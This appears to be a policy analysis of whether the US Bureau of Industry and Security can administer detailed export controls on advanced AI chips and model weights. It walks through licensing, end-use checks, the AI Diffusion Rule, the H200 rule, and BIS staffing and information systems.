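# Can Export Control Agencies Administer Detailed Controls on AI Chips and Models?

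## Export control agencies and their tools

Export controls are laws that require companies to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Many cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as radars or fast computer chips. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports and enforces the controls. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which get their legal authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

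Since October 2022, the EAR have covered the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The conditions on those chips have multiplied since then, and it is unclear whether BIS can apply them all. A control can fail because the agency has too few people, because the rule depends on a fact that no official can check, or because officials could act but choose not to for diplomatic or commercial reasons. These failures look similar from outside, but adding inspectors will help only when the cause is understaffing.

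### One shipment of AI servers

Suppose that in December 2026 a company in California sells 100 AI servers, each with eight chips, to a data center operator in Malaysia.

The seller first has to classify the servers. Each entry on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a short code that shows which controls apply. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers built around them under 4A090. Codes ending in ".z" cover products that are listed separately for another reason, such as encryption, but contain chips of the same class. Chips are mainly measured by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000, so the 800 chips in this order total 12.8 million. A seller who is unsure of the code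 can ask BIS to classify the item, or request a written opinion on how the EAR apply to a particular deal, according to *U.S. Export Controls*, a guide from the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration.

Whether the seller needs a license depends on the destination, buyer and use as well as the code. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on November 19, 2026, and added a license requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from that requirement. The seller also checks the buyer's name against the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties to whom exports need a license that BIS usually refuses.

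Some sales do not need an individual license. A license exception allows exports that meet stated conditions. One exception, in a January 2025 rule that BIS never enforced, covered up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained. Two orders the size of the Malaysian one would have fit under that limit but a third would have exceeded it, so someone would have had to track each recipient's total for the year. The other route is validated end user (VEU) status, for which BIS vets a foreign company once and then lets it receive specified items without individual licenses. BIS opened this route to data centers in October 2024. The host country also had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe there, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

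If no exception or VEU status covers the sale, the seller applies for a license through BIS's online portal. For AI chips and servers, the application must include a purchase order or equivalent contract and the total TPP of the goods, according to the regulatory text on CustomsMobile, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity on the order. BIS's licensing arm, Export Administration, then refers the case to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each separately recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action, and disagreements go up through a dispute process before BIS records the decision. *Export Controls* (2025), a study by Congress's auditor, GAO, describes this sequence. The reviewing departments often ask for conditions on a license, for instance on passing technology to China. BIS can also order a pre-license check, in which an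 official visits the buyer before BIS decides.

US Customs and Border Protection takes over at the port. The exporter files an electronic declaration of the goods, their value, the recipient and the license number, and customs officers can hold or seize cargo that does not match it. Officers see a server for a few hours at most, and their inspection cannot establish who will be using it a year later.

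US controls still apply after delivery. If the Malaysian operator resells the servers to a firm in Thailand, the EAR treat that much like the original sale. Shipping a controlled item from one foreign country to another is called a reexport. A sale to another firm inside Malaysia is an "in-country transfer" and can also require a license. If the servers go to a user, or are put to a use, that BIS has not authorized, officials call it diversion.

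To find out whether that has happened, BIS can make a post-shipment verification. This and the pre-license check are the two kinds of end-use check, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) sets out the routine. A specialist searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky transactions and picks one. BIS notifies the foreign company, its government or both, and arranges a visit through the US embassy. Usually an export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, makes the visit, looks for the goods, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings:

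- Favorable, if the user is complying with the license and the regulations.
- Unfavorable, if there are signs of diversion, unauthorized use or another violation.
- Unverified, if the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or had no office at its stated address.

A supervisor in the United States finalizes the rating. An unfavorable rating should lead to an investigation. An unverified rating should put the company on an internal watch list and may also put it on the public Unverified List, which adds restrictions on trade with the company. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had eleven export control officers in ten locations, and two agents flew out from the United States to cover other countries.

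BIS's second arm, Export Enforcement, conducts investigations, and its special agents have police powers in the United States. BIS can impose civil penalties by itself, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. The two agencies pursued parallel cases against Cadence Design Systems, a US maker of chip-design software. BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know that one of its customers was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025, and the combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Cadence's own files held evidence of who the customer was, and the company was within reach of a US court, but neither is necessarily true of a reseller in a third country.

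### Reach abroad

Most advanced AI chips never pass through the United States on their way to a foreign buyer. Factories in Asia make them, and assemblers there often build the servers too. US law reaches these goods through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, which can bring an item made abroad under the EAR in two ways. The item may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, as when engineers design a chip with American design tools. Or it may come from a plant that is itself such a product, or that has a major component that is one, such as an essential manufacturing machine. Since chipmakers everywhere depend on American tools, the second test covers many foreign-made chips.

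Each rule then adds its own test of what the item is and where, or to whom, it is going. The advanced computing rule applies to AI chips and the computers that contain them. In 2024 it covered listed groups of countries, plus companies headquartered in China and certain other states, wherever they operated. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that its geographic scope is now worldwide. When an item falls under the EAR, the seller has to work through the same questions as the company in California, even if it has never dealt with an American agency. The sale does not necessarily need a license.

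Bosch, the German engineering group, failed to comply with a foreign direct product rule dating from 2020. Two of its German subsidiaries made sensors and automotive software for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and the rule required US licenses for these goods because the plants' essential equipment was the direct product of US technology. BIS imposed a civil penalty of about $36 million in June 2026 and said that Bosch's small US export controls team had lacked the expertise and resources to deal with the new rule, Miller & Chevalier report. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing Bosch's self-disclosure and cooperation.

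BIS could penalize Bosch because Bosch came forward and has a large American business to protect. BIS's legal authority over a chip does not extend to the building that houses it, so an export control officer in Malaysia cannot search a data center, seize a server or compel a witness unless the Malaysian state agrees. A host government can also block a visit altogether. Such obstruction is one of the listed grounds for putting a company on the Unverified List, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. From Washington, BIS can cut a company off from future American goods, which is a serious threat to an established firm but much less so to a trading company set up for a single deal. Under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the US control system.

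BIS relies on its foreign counterparts to enforce controls abroad. Germany has a federal export control office, and in Singapore the customs service licenses strategic goods. These agencies enforce their own countries' laws, so local officers may have no grounds to stop a resale that local law does not forbid. Governments try to narrow such gaps by agreeing on common lists, either through standing groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement or case by case. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom drew up a joint list of goods to keep from Russia, which grew from 38 items in July 2023 to 50 by February 2024. Controls on chips are less closely aligned. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report*, BIS acknowledged that US and allied controls still do not align in some areas, and singled out chipmaking equipment.

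### Coarse and fine-grained rules

A ban on sending AI servers to North Korea is a coarse rule that depends on one fact, the destination, which the exporter must declare and a customs officer can read. A controlled server found in Pyongyang is also proof of a violation, regardless of who owns it or what it is computing.

A fine-grained rule depends on many facts. The November 2026 rule, for example, requires a license when the exporter has "knowledge" (which in the EAR includes a reason to know) that the chips will go into a data center supplying more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The same test applies after delivery if the use of the chips changes.

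Even if BIS licensed the sale to the Malaysian data center, the operator could later need a new license without moving any servers. For example, a tenant with a Chinese parent might rent 700 of the 800 chips in January, which comes to 11.2 million TPP and is below the licensing threshold. If the same tenant rents the other 100 in June, the total rises to 12.8 million and the operator needs a new license. It might not need one if the tenant only runs product recommendations for an online shop, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems. It might have needed one in January if the data center shares its workload with a second one where the tenant also rents chips, because linked sites count together. A sale of shares between January and June could also give a Singaporean tenant a Chinese parent. An export control officer who counted the chips in either month would find all 800 in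 the right racks, but the count would not show who owns the tenant, what the tenant runs, or whether the site is linked to another.

Who holds these facts matters as much as how many there are. The operator knows the rental contracts but may not know who is behind the tenant, and the tenant may be the only one who knows what it is computing. Under the policy BIS adopted in January 2026 for selling certain chips to China, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States, according to the Federal Register. Only the manufacturer has the figures for that ratio, and they change with every order.

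Coarse and fine-grained controls differ in degree. Smugglers can defeat a coarse ban by writing a false destination on the form, and a ban on AI chip exports to Malaysia would shut out many legitimate data centers along with the suspect ones. Finer distinctions are meant to spare legitimate trade, but they also need explaining. In May 2026 BIS issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* to clarify that a Chinese company's subsidiaries outside China need licenses too, a requirement it had introduced in November 2023.

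### The AI chip rules in outline

BIS has to administer every measure below, but it did not write all of them. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council (the president's security staff) wrote the latest one, according to the BIS announcement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

- October 2022: BIS issues the first controls on advanced AI chips, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).
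- October 2023: BIS rewrites ECCN 3A090 and adds the ".z" codes, in a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- October 2024: BIS opens validated end user status to data centers.
- December 2024: BIS adds foreign direct product rules and refines the chip controls, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide tiers for chips and a new code, 4E091, for model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model), in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).
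- January 16, 2025: BIS gives chip factories and packagers new duties to vet their customers, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own by half or more, in the "Affiliates Rule".
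- November 2025: BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule until November 9, 2026, by a notice in the Federal Register (2025), amid trade talks with China.
- January 2026: BIS moves some chip sales to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- November 2026: BIS adds the remote-access control and the license requirement for five more countries, and removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

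## What the AI chip rules ask an agency to do

The AI Diffusion Rule would have given BIS more to administer than any other measure on AI chips. Under the earlier chip rules, officials mostly had to decide whether a particular buyer should have a particular chip. Because the AI Diffusion Rule's controls depended on quantities, officials would also have needed running totals of the computing power that each country, each large data center company and each small buyer already had.

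### Three groups of countries

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, then eased the requirement according to the buyer's country. The terms were easiest for buyers in 18 partners of the United States, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company there could buy without a license if its headquarters and ultimate parent were in the United States or any of the 18 partners. It first had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to firms from outside this group or rent them to such firms for training the most advanced models. The seller had to file the certificate with BIS only if the buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 15,800 chips of the kind in the Malaysian order (16,000 TPP each).

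BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5. Well over a hundred other countries, including India, Malaysia and Brazil, fell into a middle tier. Each could receive 790 million TPP under license between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS would presume approval up to that limit and deny applications above it. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could get a limit up to twice as high.

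Officials would first have had to place every buyer in a group based on both location and ownership, which sometimes conflict. A data center in France with an Indian parent fits two of the rule's review policies. The presumption of approval applies because the chips are going to France, and the capped policy applies because the parent is in a middle-group country. If BIS had applied the cap, it would also have had to decide which country's total the order counted against, since the formula added up the TPP licensed to each destination and the destination here is France. An American cloud company building in Malaysia raises the same problem in reverse. BIS could have settled both cases with a page of guidance, but tracing each buyer's ultimate parent would have taken longer.

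### Small orders and large companies

The small-order exception limited each ultimate parent to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,680 chips, from all sellers combined. No seller could tell from its own books whether a buyer was still under the limit, so the buyer had to certify that it was. The seller then had to email a copy of the certificate to BIS within 30 days of the export, and the buyer had to email BIS once it reached the limit. Sellers also had to notify BIS before any single shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or 200 chips.

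The certificate had blanks for the buyer's name and for a general description of the goods with their control codes, but none for the quantity, so BIS could not have worked out a buyer's total by adding up certificates. A buyer that took nine shipments of 199 chips in a year, each from a different seller, would have ended the year with 28.7 million TPP. That is over the limit, although no single shipment was large enough to require advance notice. BIS could have looked up the customs declarations for goods leaving an American port, but servers that an assembler in Asia sent straight to the buyer would not have had a U.S. declaration.

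Large data center companies could apply for one of two forms of validated end user status. Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could seek universal status, which allowed them to build almost anywhere outside Macau and Group D:5 on a single authorization. A company with universal status could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the partner group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. A company's total included the chips of its parents and subsidiaries.

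These percentages are harder to police than a fixed number. An American company with a million chips could install up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia. If it then scrapped 100,000 old chips in Texas, its total would fall to 900,000 and its ceiling in Malaysia to 63,000. A Malaysian site with 68,000 chips would then exceed the ceiling, but an export control officer couldn't tell by counting the chips there, because the ceiling depends on the company's total.

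The other permission, national status, was also open to companies from the middle group. Each company's ceiling in each country rose in steps from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027, so BIS would have had to compare installed chips with a new ceiling nearly every quarter. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed the permission. Chips under this status did not count towards the country's limit of 790 million TPP, which constrained only buyers BIS had not vetted. Three companies with national status could therefore have held about 15.2 billion TPP in one country by 2027, or 19 times the national limit.

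### One country's account

Suppose BIS opens Malaysia's account in 2025, and all the chips are of the 16,000-TPP kind. Four sellers are competing for ordinary licensed sales.

| Event | Change (million TPP) | Room left (million TPP) |
|---|---|---|
| BIS opens the account | | 790 |
| BIS licenses seller A to ship 20,000 chips | −320 | 470 |
| BIS licenses seller B to ship 15,000 chips | −240 | 230 |
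| Seller C ships 1,600 chips under the small-order exception | none | 230 |
| Seller A's license expires with 5,000 chips unshipped | +80, if BIS credits them | 310 |
| A data center resells 2,000 chips to a firm in Thailand | +32, if BIS credits them | 342 |
| Seller D applies to ship 20,000 chips | −320 | 22 |

The first two sales are easy to record because BIS planned to base its count on the purchase orders in the applications. Seller C's chips count toward the buyer's yearly total but not toward the national account, because the formula covers only licensed TPP.

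Crediting unused amounts back to the national limit is harder. Licenses for these chips generally ran for one year, and sellers do not always ship everything they are licensed to ship. The regulation described the limit as a cap on installed computing power, but it required BIS to measure progress toward the cap by adding up the amounts it had licensed. To credit back seller A's unused 80 million TPP, someone would have had to compare the license with shipping records, including those of factories outside the United States.

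BIS also said that chips would stop counting if their owners lost, damaged, moved or resold them, or if the chips failed. It would probably learn of the resale to Thailand, since that needs a separate license and counts toward Thailand's total. If the data center instead reported that 2,000 chips had burned out, BIS would have only the operator's word unless an officer inspected the site. The operator would have a reason to exaggerate, because each chip it wrote off would make room for another.

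Seller D's application for 320 million TPP fits under the limit only if BIS has entered both credits. With just one, the room left is 310 or 262 million TPP, depending on which was entered. Seller D cannot see which credits BIS has entered or how much room is left. BIS promised to publish regular updates on each country's total, but these would have been aggregates, and they would presumably have left out applications still under review at four departments.

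It was also unclear which exports counted toward the total. BIS said it would count exports from January 13, 2025, when the rule took effect, but sellers did not have to comply until May 15. Chips could go to Malaysia without the new license during those four months, so BIS would have had no licenses to count. The preamble described the total as the TPP licensed "in a given calendar year", while the regulation counted cumulatively from 2025. If the preamble was right, the total would reset each January and seller D would only have to wait until then. The regulation's wording would normally prevail, but an exporter planning a three-year project would have wanted BIS to confirm that in writing.

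### H200-class chips for China

The January 2026 rule is much narrower. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews exports to China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from third countries and sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. Chips made in Asia therefore have to pass through the United States on their way to China, giving officials a chance to inspect them. Officials don't have that chance with most AI chips.

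Applicants must make many certifications. BIS committed to routinely confirming the relevant parts by whatever methods it thought appropriate, but did not specify those methods. The table shows what seems possible.

| What the applicant certifies | How BIS could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications | Read the report of an independent US laboratory | Whether the untested chips match the sample |
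| Exports to China and Macau are no more than 50% of US shipments of the same product | Add up licenses and customs declarations, and audit the maker's US sales | Whether US customers kept the chips in the United States |
| US supply is sufficient and no US order will wait longer | Inspect the maker's order book and delivery dates | Whether US customers would have got chips sooner without the Chinese sale |
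| Production for China takes no factory capacity from US users | Ask the maker and the factory for production plans | What the factory would otherwise have made |
| No military use and no barred party | Screen names, and visit the site if China allows it | Concealed owners, and use after the visit |
| The data center screens its customers and has physical security | Read the description, and inspect the site and its records | Whether staff follow the procedures |
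| A list of remote users in or from eight countries, including China and Russia | Screen the names and compare them with rental contracts | Customers who sign up later or hide their ownership |

BIS can rely most on the laboratory test. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. A company from Macau or a Group D:5 country may not control it. The laboratory picks a representative sample from each batch, and the exporter must send BIS the results before shipping. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time. The test takes officials little time, since the exporter pays for it, but it only guards against a chip that is faster than the exporter declared and does not track where the chip goes afterwards.

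BIS can partly check the 50% cap, which compares exports to China with shipments to US customers. Every export to China under the policy needs a license and leaves from an American port, so BIS has its own record of those. It depends on the manufacturer for the total shipped to US customers since the product went on sale. Only shipments for use in the United States count, but a cloud company may buy servers in Virginia and later install them in Ireland without telling the chip's maker.

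The cap also means that officials cannot judge each application on its own. Suppose a manufacturer has shipped 400,000 chips of one model to US customers, so that 200,000 may go to China. Three exporters then apply to send 80,000 each. Each application is well below the cap, but together they exceed it by 40,000. The official who handles the third has to know how many chips BIS approved in the first two, and ideally how many of those chips the exporters shipped.

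BIS cannot fully verify an applicant's claims about US supply, however much it checks. An auditor can see whether a customer in Ohio received its order on time, but the applicant must also certify that capacity which "would otherwise be used" for American customers will not go to China. That depends on what a factory would have done under different orders. BIS could set a proxy it can check, such as a maximum delivery time for US customers. The rule mentions normal lead times but gives no number.

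The list of remote users goes out of date quickly, because it names the customers the data center intends to serve at the time of the application, and a rental business gains and loses customers every week. Most users of a data center in China will be Chinese, so the list may well be long, and officials would have to repeat the screening to keep it useful. The data center also has to promise that no barred party will get remote access to the chips, and the applicant passes that promise on to BIS. In most of these certifications, an American exporter vouches for the conduct of a Chinese company that BIS has little power to inspect.

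### A license requirement for five countries

The November 2026 license requirement does not oblige anyone to keep a national total. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose Malaysia and the other four countries because it judged their risk of diversion to be higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The same rule restored the older license requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster explains.

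A company selling AI chips to a buyer in Malaysia has to find out who owns the buyer. American buyers are exempt, but the seller still has to report sales to them. If the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will presume that the license should be denied.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that the test for Chinese ownership applies everywhere outside the United States. A seller to India therefore has to establish ownership even though India is not on the list of five. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate direct and indirect ownership themselves. Its officials have to judge whether the companies did so properly, which usually means reading corporate records from several countries.

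The exclusion for American companies should remove a good deal of licensing, since large US cloud companies are among the main builders of data centers abroad. But it could also attract abuse, because it covers firms with US headquarters as well as those with a US parent, and a company can choose where to put its headquarters more easily than it can change its owners. A trading company might open a small office in California and call it the headquarters. BIS would then have to decide what counts as a headquarters, using a report from a seller who wants the deal to go through. A genuine American buyer could also resell the servers to a Malaysian firm. That transfer would need a license, but the buyer would have to apply for it.

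### Counting applications

BIS published workload forecasts for both of its January rules. It expected the AI Diffusion Rule to bring 800 more submissions, without specifying a period, and the H200 rule to bring 100 more license applications a year. The agency received about 38,000 applications in 2023. The H200 rule's 100 applications would add about 0.3% to that load, and the AI Diffusion Rule's 800 submissions would add about 2% if that figure is also yearly.

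Both forecasts come from a statement that US agencies must make about the paperwork a rule creates for the public, so they cover the hours exporters spend on the forms, not the hours officials spend reviewing them. BIS estimated that the 100 H200 applications would add 28.3 hours of work, or 17 minutes each. The same notice gives 29.7 minutes as the usual time for the application form. Neither figure leaves much time to collect a list of remote users from a data center in Shanghai or calculate the ratio of Chinese to American shipments.

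For the H200 rule, the number of applications almost certainly understates the work. Each application comes with nine sets of certifications, so a hundred of them would give officials about 900 to examine, and the 50% cap makes them look at other applications too. Some of this work is shared, however. Few companies make chips of this class, and once BIS has a manufacturer's US sales figures for a product it can use them for several applications. If an H200 application took twenty times as long as an average one, the hundred would equal 2,000 ordinary applications, or about 5% of the 2023 total. That is a substantial load for the few people who understand AI chips, but it would not overwhelm the agency as a whole. (The factor of twenty is only an illustration, as BIS has published no such figure.)

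Much of the extra work under the AI Diffusion Rule would not have come from license applications. Officials would have had to maintain the national accounts, vet data center companies, track those companies' quarterly ceilings, and negotiate assurances with foreign governments. They would also have had to read the certificates for small orders. BIS noted in its estimate that exporters rarely have to submit anything when they use a license exception, but the exception for small orders required a certificate for every export. It is unclear whether the 800 submissions included these certificates.

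Many of the applications would have been simple. BIS planned to presume approval for buyers in countries far below their limits, and most countries in the middle group would never have come near 50,000 high-end chips. Only a few accounts would have needed close attention.

The five-country rule also creates work besides processing applications. Sales to American companies generate reports, which are only useful if someone reads them and occasionally checks a buyer's ownership.

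### Was the AI Diffusion Rule workable?

BIS dropped the rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. The administrative case against it is strong. Several of its limits depended on facts BIS could not independently learn, such as how many chips had failed in a Malaysian data center, or what share of a cloud company's worldwide computing power was in one country. The rule tracked national limits by destination, small orders by ultimate parent, and percentage caps by whole corporate group, and one purchase could affect more than one of these. A shared national limit would also have encouraged companies to apply early and for more than they needed, before competitors used up the room. The purchase order requirement gave some protection against that, but BIS allowed orders conditional on getting the license, which a buyer can easily sign.

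Its defenders can reply that the most important number, the national total, was also the easiest to track. BIS issues the licenses, and applicants had to declare the TPP. If officials had ignored failed chips and unused licenses, they could have tracked each country's total on a spreadsheet. The result would have been too strict on some countries but consistent, and BIS could have corrected it once a year. The worldwide requirement would also have given the government a much better view of where chips were going, which was one of BIS's reasons for imposing it.

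The exceptions were meant to keep the number of licenses down. A company with universal status could equip dozens of data centers under one authorization, where it might otherwise have needed a license for each purchase. Universities and small firms would rarely have exceeded the small-order limit. Another exception let manufacturers move chips between factories and warehouses without using up any country's allocation. They had to record the chips entering and leaving each site and update the records at least every six months. BIS kept this exception when it removed most of the rule in November 2026.

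The exceptions would have saved a great deal of work compared with worldwide licensing without exceptions, but probably not compared with the 2024 rules. Before 2025, sellers already needed licenses for many countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, and the exceptions would have removed an existing burden there. In countries such as Malaysia and India, most buyers had needed no license, so the exceptions would only have softened a requirement that the same rule introduced. BIS forecast that submissions would increase overall.

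The rule looks workable as a system of licenses with approximate national limits, but not as a precise measure of who had how much computing power. The small-order exception needed at least a quantity on the certificate and a database instead of an email inbox. The percentage caps needed audited figures from the companies. BIS could have made these changes without altering the structure of the rule, though it would have needed staff to review the information it received.

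The simpler rule that replaced the AI Diffusion Rule does not always reduce licensing. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the order of 100 servers for Malaysia would not have needed a license if the operator had no Chinese parent and had not used up its yearly limit. The seller would have notified BIS in advance and submitted a certificate. Since November 2026, the same order has needed an individual license unless the buyer is American, and officials in four departments may have to review it. If the buyer were in India and had no Chinese parent, the seller would now need neither a license nor a certificate under these rules, and BIS might never learn of the sale.

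## Staff, budgets and information systems

Between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, BIS's annual budget roughly doubled to $191 million, a rise of 52% after inflation. The number of funded positions, filled or vacant, rose from 403 to 585. According to GAO's June 2025 audit, very few of the new positions went to licensing. Export Administration, the arm that reviews applications and writes the rules, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Export Enforcement grew from 171 to 247. More than half of the new positions, 104, went to a new office that keeps Chinese and Russian technology out of American supply chains, such as those for internet-connected cars.

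Licensing got some help from money Congress approved after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. BIS could not use those funds to create permanent jobs, so it hired 57 temporary staff and later moved 56 of them into vacant permanent positions, including 30 in Export Administration. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the agency's 585 positions were vacant, including 14 in Export Administration.

### Applications per position

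The work grew faster than the licensing staff. BIS gave GAO these figures for Export Administration:

| Task | 2013 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Rulings on whether a particular deal needed a license | 2,222 | 3,411 | +54% |
| Requests to classify an item | 5,577 | 3,700 | −34% |
| Reviews of which agency controls an item | 1,203 | 191 | −84% |
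| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | +151% |

BIS received about 114 applications per position in 2013 and 174 in 2023 (using the 2024 count of positions). This ratio is only a rough indication of the strain, because it counts an application to export hunting rifles the same as one for 800 AI chips. Part of the increase comes from firearms cases, many of which BIS took over from the State Department in 2020. Some of the other paperwork shrank, so the total for the first four rows of the table rose less, from 156 items per position in 2013 to 208 in 2023, or about a third.

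The ratio also includes all 218 staff in Export Administration, whether or not they work on licenses. The unit also helps to screen foreign investments, ensures that the United States meets the reporting and inspection requirements of nonproliferation treaties, and sets priorities for defense contracts. It also investigates whether imports, such as semiconductors, threaten national security, and these investigations are the legal basis for many of the recent tariffs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists investigations open in 2025 on eight groups of products, from copper to commercial aircraft.

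### The missing workload model

A workload model would be better than this ratio. The simplest version lists each task the staff perform, how often it comes up and how long it takes. GAO also expects such a model to account for risk, involve the people who know the work, and use reliable data.

Suppose that an average application takes five hours of officers' time and that an officer has 1,500 hours a year left after leave, training and meetings. The 37,943 applications in 2023 would then need about 126 officers, or 177 if the average were seven hours. If a hundred applications to sell H200-class chips to China each took twenty times the average, they would need another seven to nine officers who understand chips. These hours are invented, but they show why the time per application matters as much as the number of applications. BIS's figures don't include how long applications take officers.

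In June 2016, BIS completed a five-year budget strategy based on its tasks, how often they were done and how many hours they took. The strategy recommended a path of growth for 2018 to 2022. GAO searched the budget requests for those years and found no mention of the plan after fiscal 2017. BIS officials could not explain what had happened to it because the employees who had worked on it had left.

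In March 2024 the Commerce Department's policy office wrote a new assessment, which called for more enforcement staff and technical experts. BIS told GAO that the numbers came from a staffing model, but the material it provided did not include the model. BIS also provided no analysis to support the positions it had requested from Congress each year, so GAO could not reproduce the figures. Only the new supply chain office within BIS had a proper outside assessment, in which the consulting firm Deloitte estimated its workload and staff in 2021.

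BIS defended its lack of a long-term workforce plan by saying that its budget is too volatile to plan more than a year ahead and that spending caps force it to cut its requests anyway. Those constraints might keep BIS from carrying out a plan, but they are a weaker reason for not having one, since an agency that expects to get less than it needs has to know which work to drop. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write such a plan, along with three others on sharing information and consulting other departments. In December 2025, Commerce told GAO that it did not intend to respond further, and all four recommendations remained open.

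### How information reaches the reviewers

Reviewers at the Departments of Defense, Energy and State told GAO that they often lack easy access to what BIS knows about the foreign buyer. As of April 2025, an application and the documents related to it passed through four systems:

1. BIS processes the application in an unclassified database of its own, called CUESS.
2. CUESS sends the application to USXPORTS, a classified system that belongs to the Defense Department. Reviewers in the other departments read it there and enter their recommendations.
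3. BIS may also write a report on how likely the foreign parties are to divert the goods. It keeps these reports on a classified SharePoint site and does not upload them to USXPORTS. Few reviewers have access to the site, and getting access takes time.
4. If the departments disagree about the application, BIS sends them the relevant material by classified email before they meet to settle the dispute.

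A reviewer at the Energy Department who opens an application in USXPORTS may therefore not know that a report on the buyer exists. Some reviewers get around this by recommending denial, which creates a disagreement and leads to a meeting, before which everyone gets the documents. This is sensible for the individual reviewer, but it makes officials from several departments prepare for a dispute that one shared file could have prevented. The number of disputed cases also overstates how often the departments disagree. GAO does not estimate how often reviewers do this.

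Reviewers may not see an existing report on a buyer, which is a particular problem for AI chips because the decision now often depends on who owns the buyer. Extra reviewers would not help much, since they would have the same trouble finding the report. The missing resource is software. Communication about finished licenses was also poor. Defense officials discovered that BIS had removed conditions from some licenses only when they looked up old cases as precedents.

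BIS agreed that no single system holds everything the reviewers need. It suggested letting CUESS pass its documents on to USXPORTS and building a shared portal for classified material, but said that any new sharing functions in USXPORTS would be up to the Defense Department. BIS asked for $3.5 million in fiscal 2025 to start modernizing its systems, but Congress kept the agency's funding at the 2024 level. The 2026 request listed two increases, for enforcement and for technical staff, and did not mention a new licensing database in either. The $3.5 million would have been about 3% of the extra money BIS sought for 2026.

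### Who left in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the heads of Commerce and BIS that the department had lost "roughly 20% of its staff", and linked this to delays at BIS. The figure comes from GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), which studied 11 large agencies with health or safety missions. It covers the whole Commerce Department, including the weather service and the Census Bureau. GAO gave separate figures only for components with more than 10,000 employees, so it gave none for BIS. A reader of Warren's letter could easily mistake the 20% for a figure about BIS, although she attributes it to the department and also asks how many people have left the bureau.

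The 20% figure also measures departures, not the net fall in staff. In 2025, 9,521 people left Commerce, or 21.0% of its average workforce. The department also hired people, so its staff fell by less, from 48,804 to 42,084.

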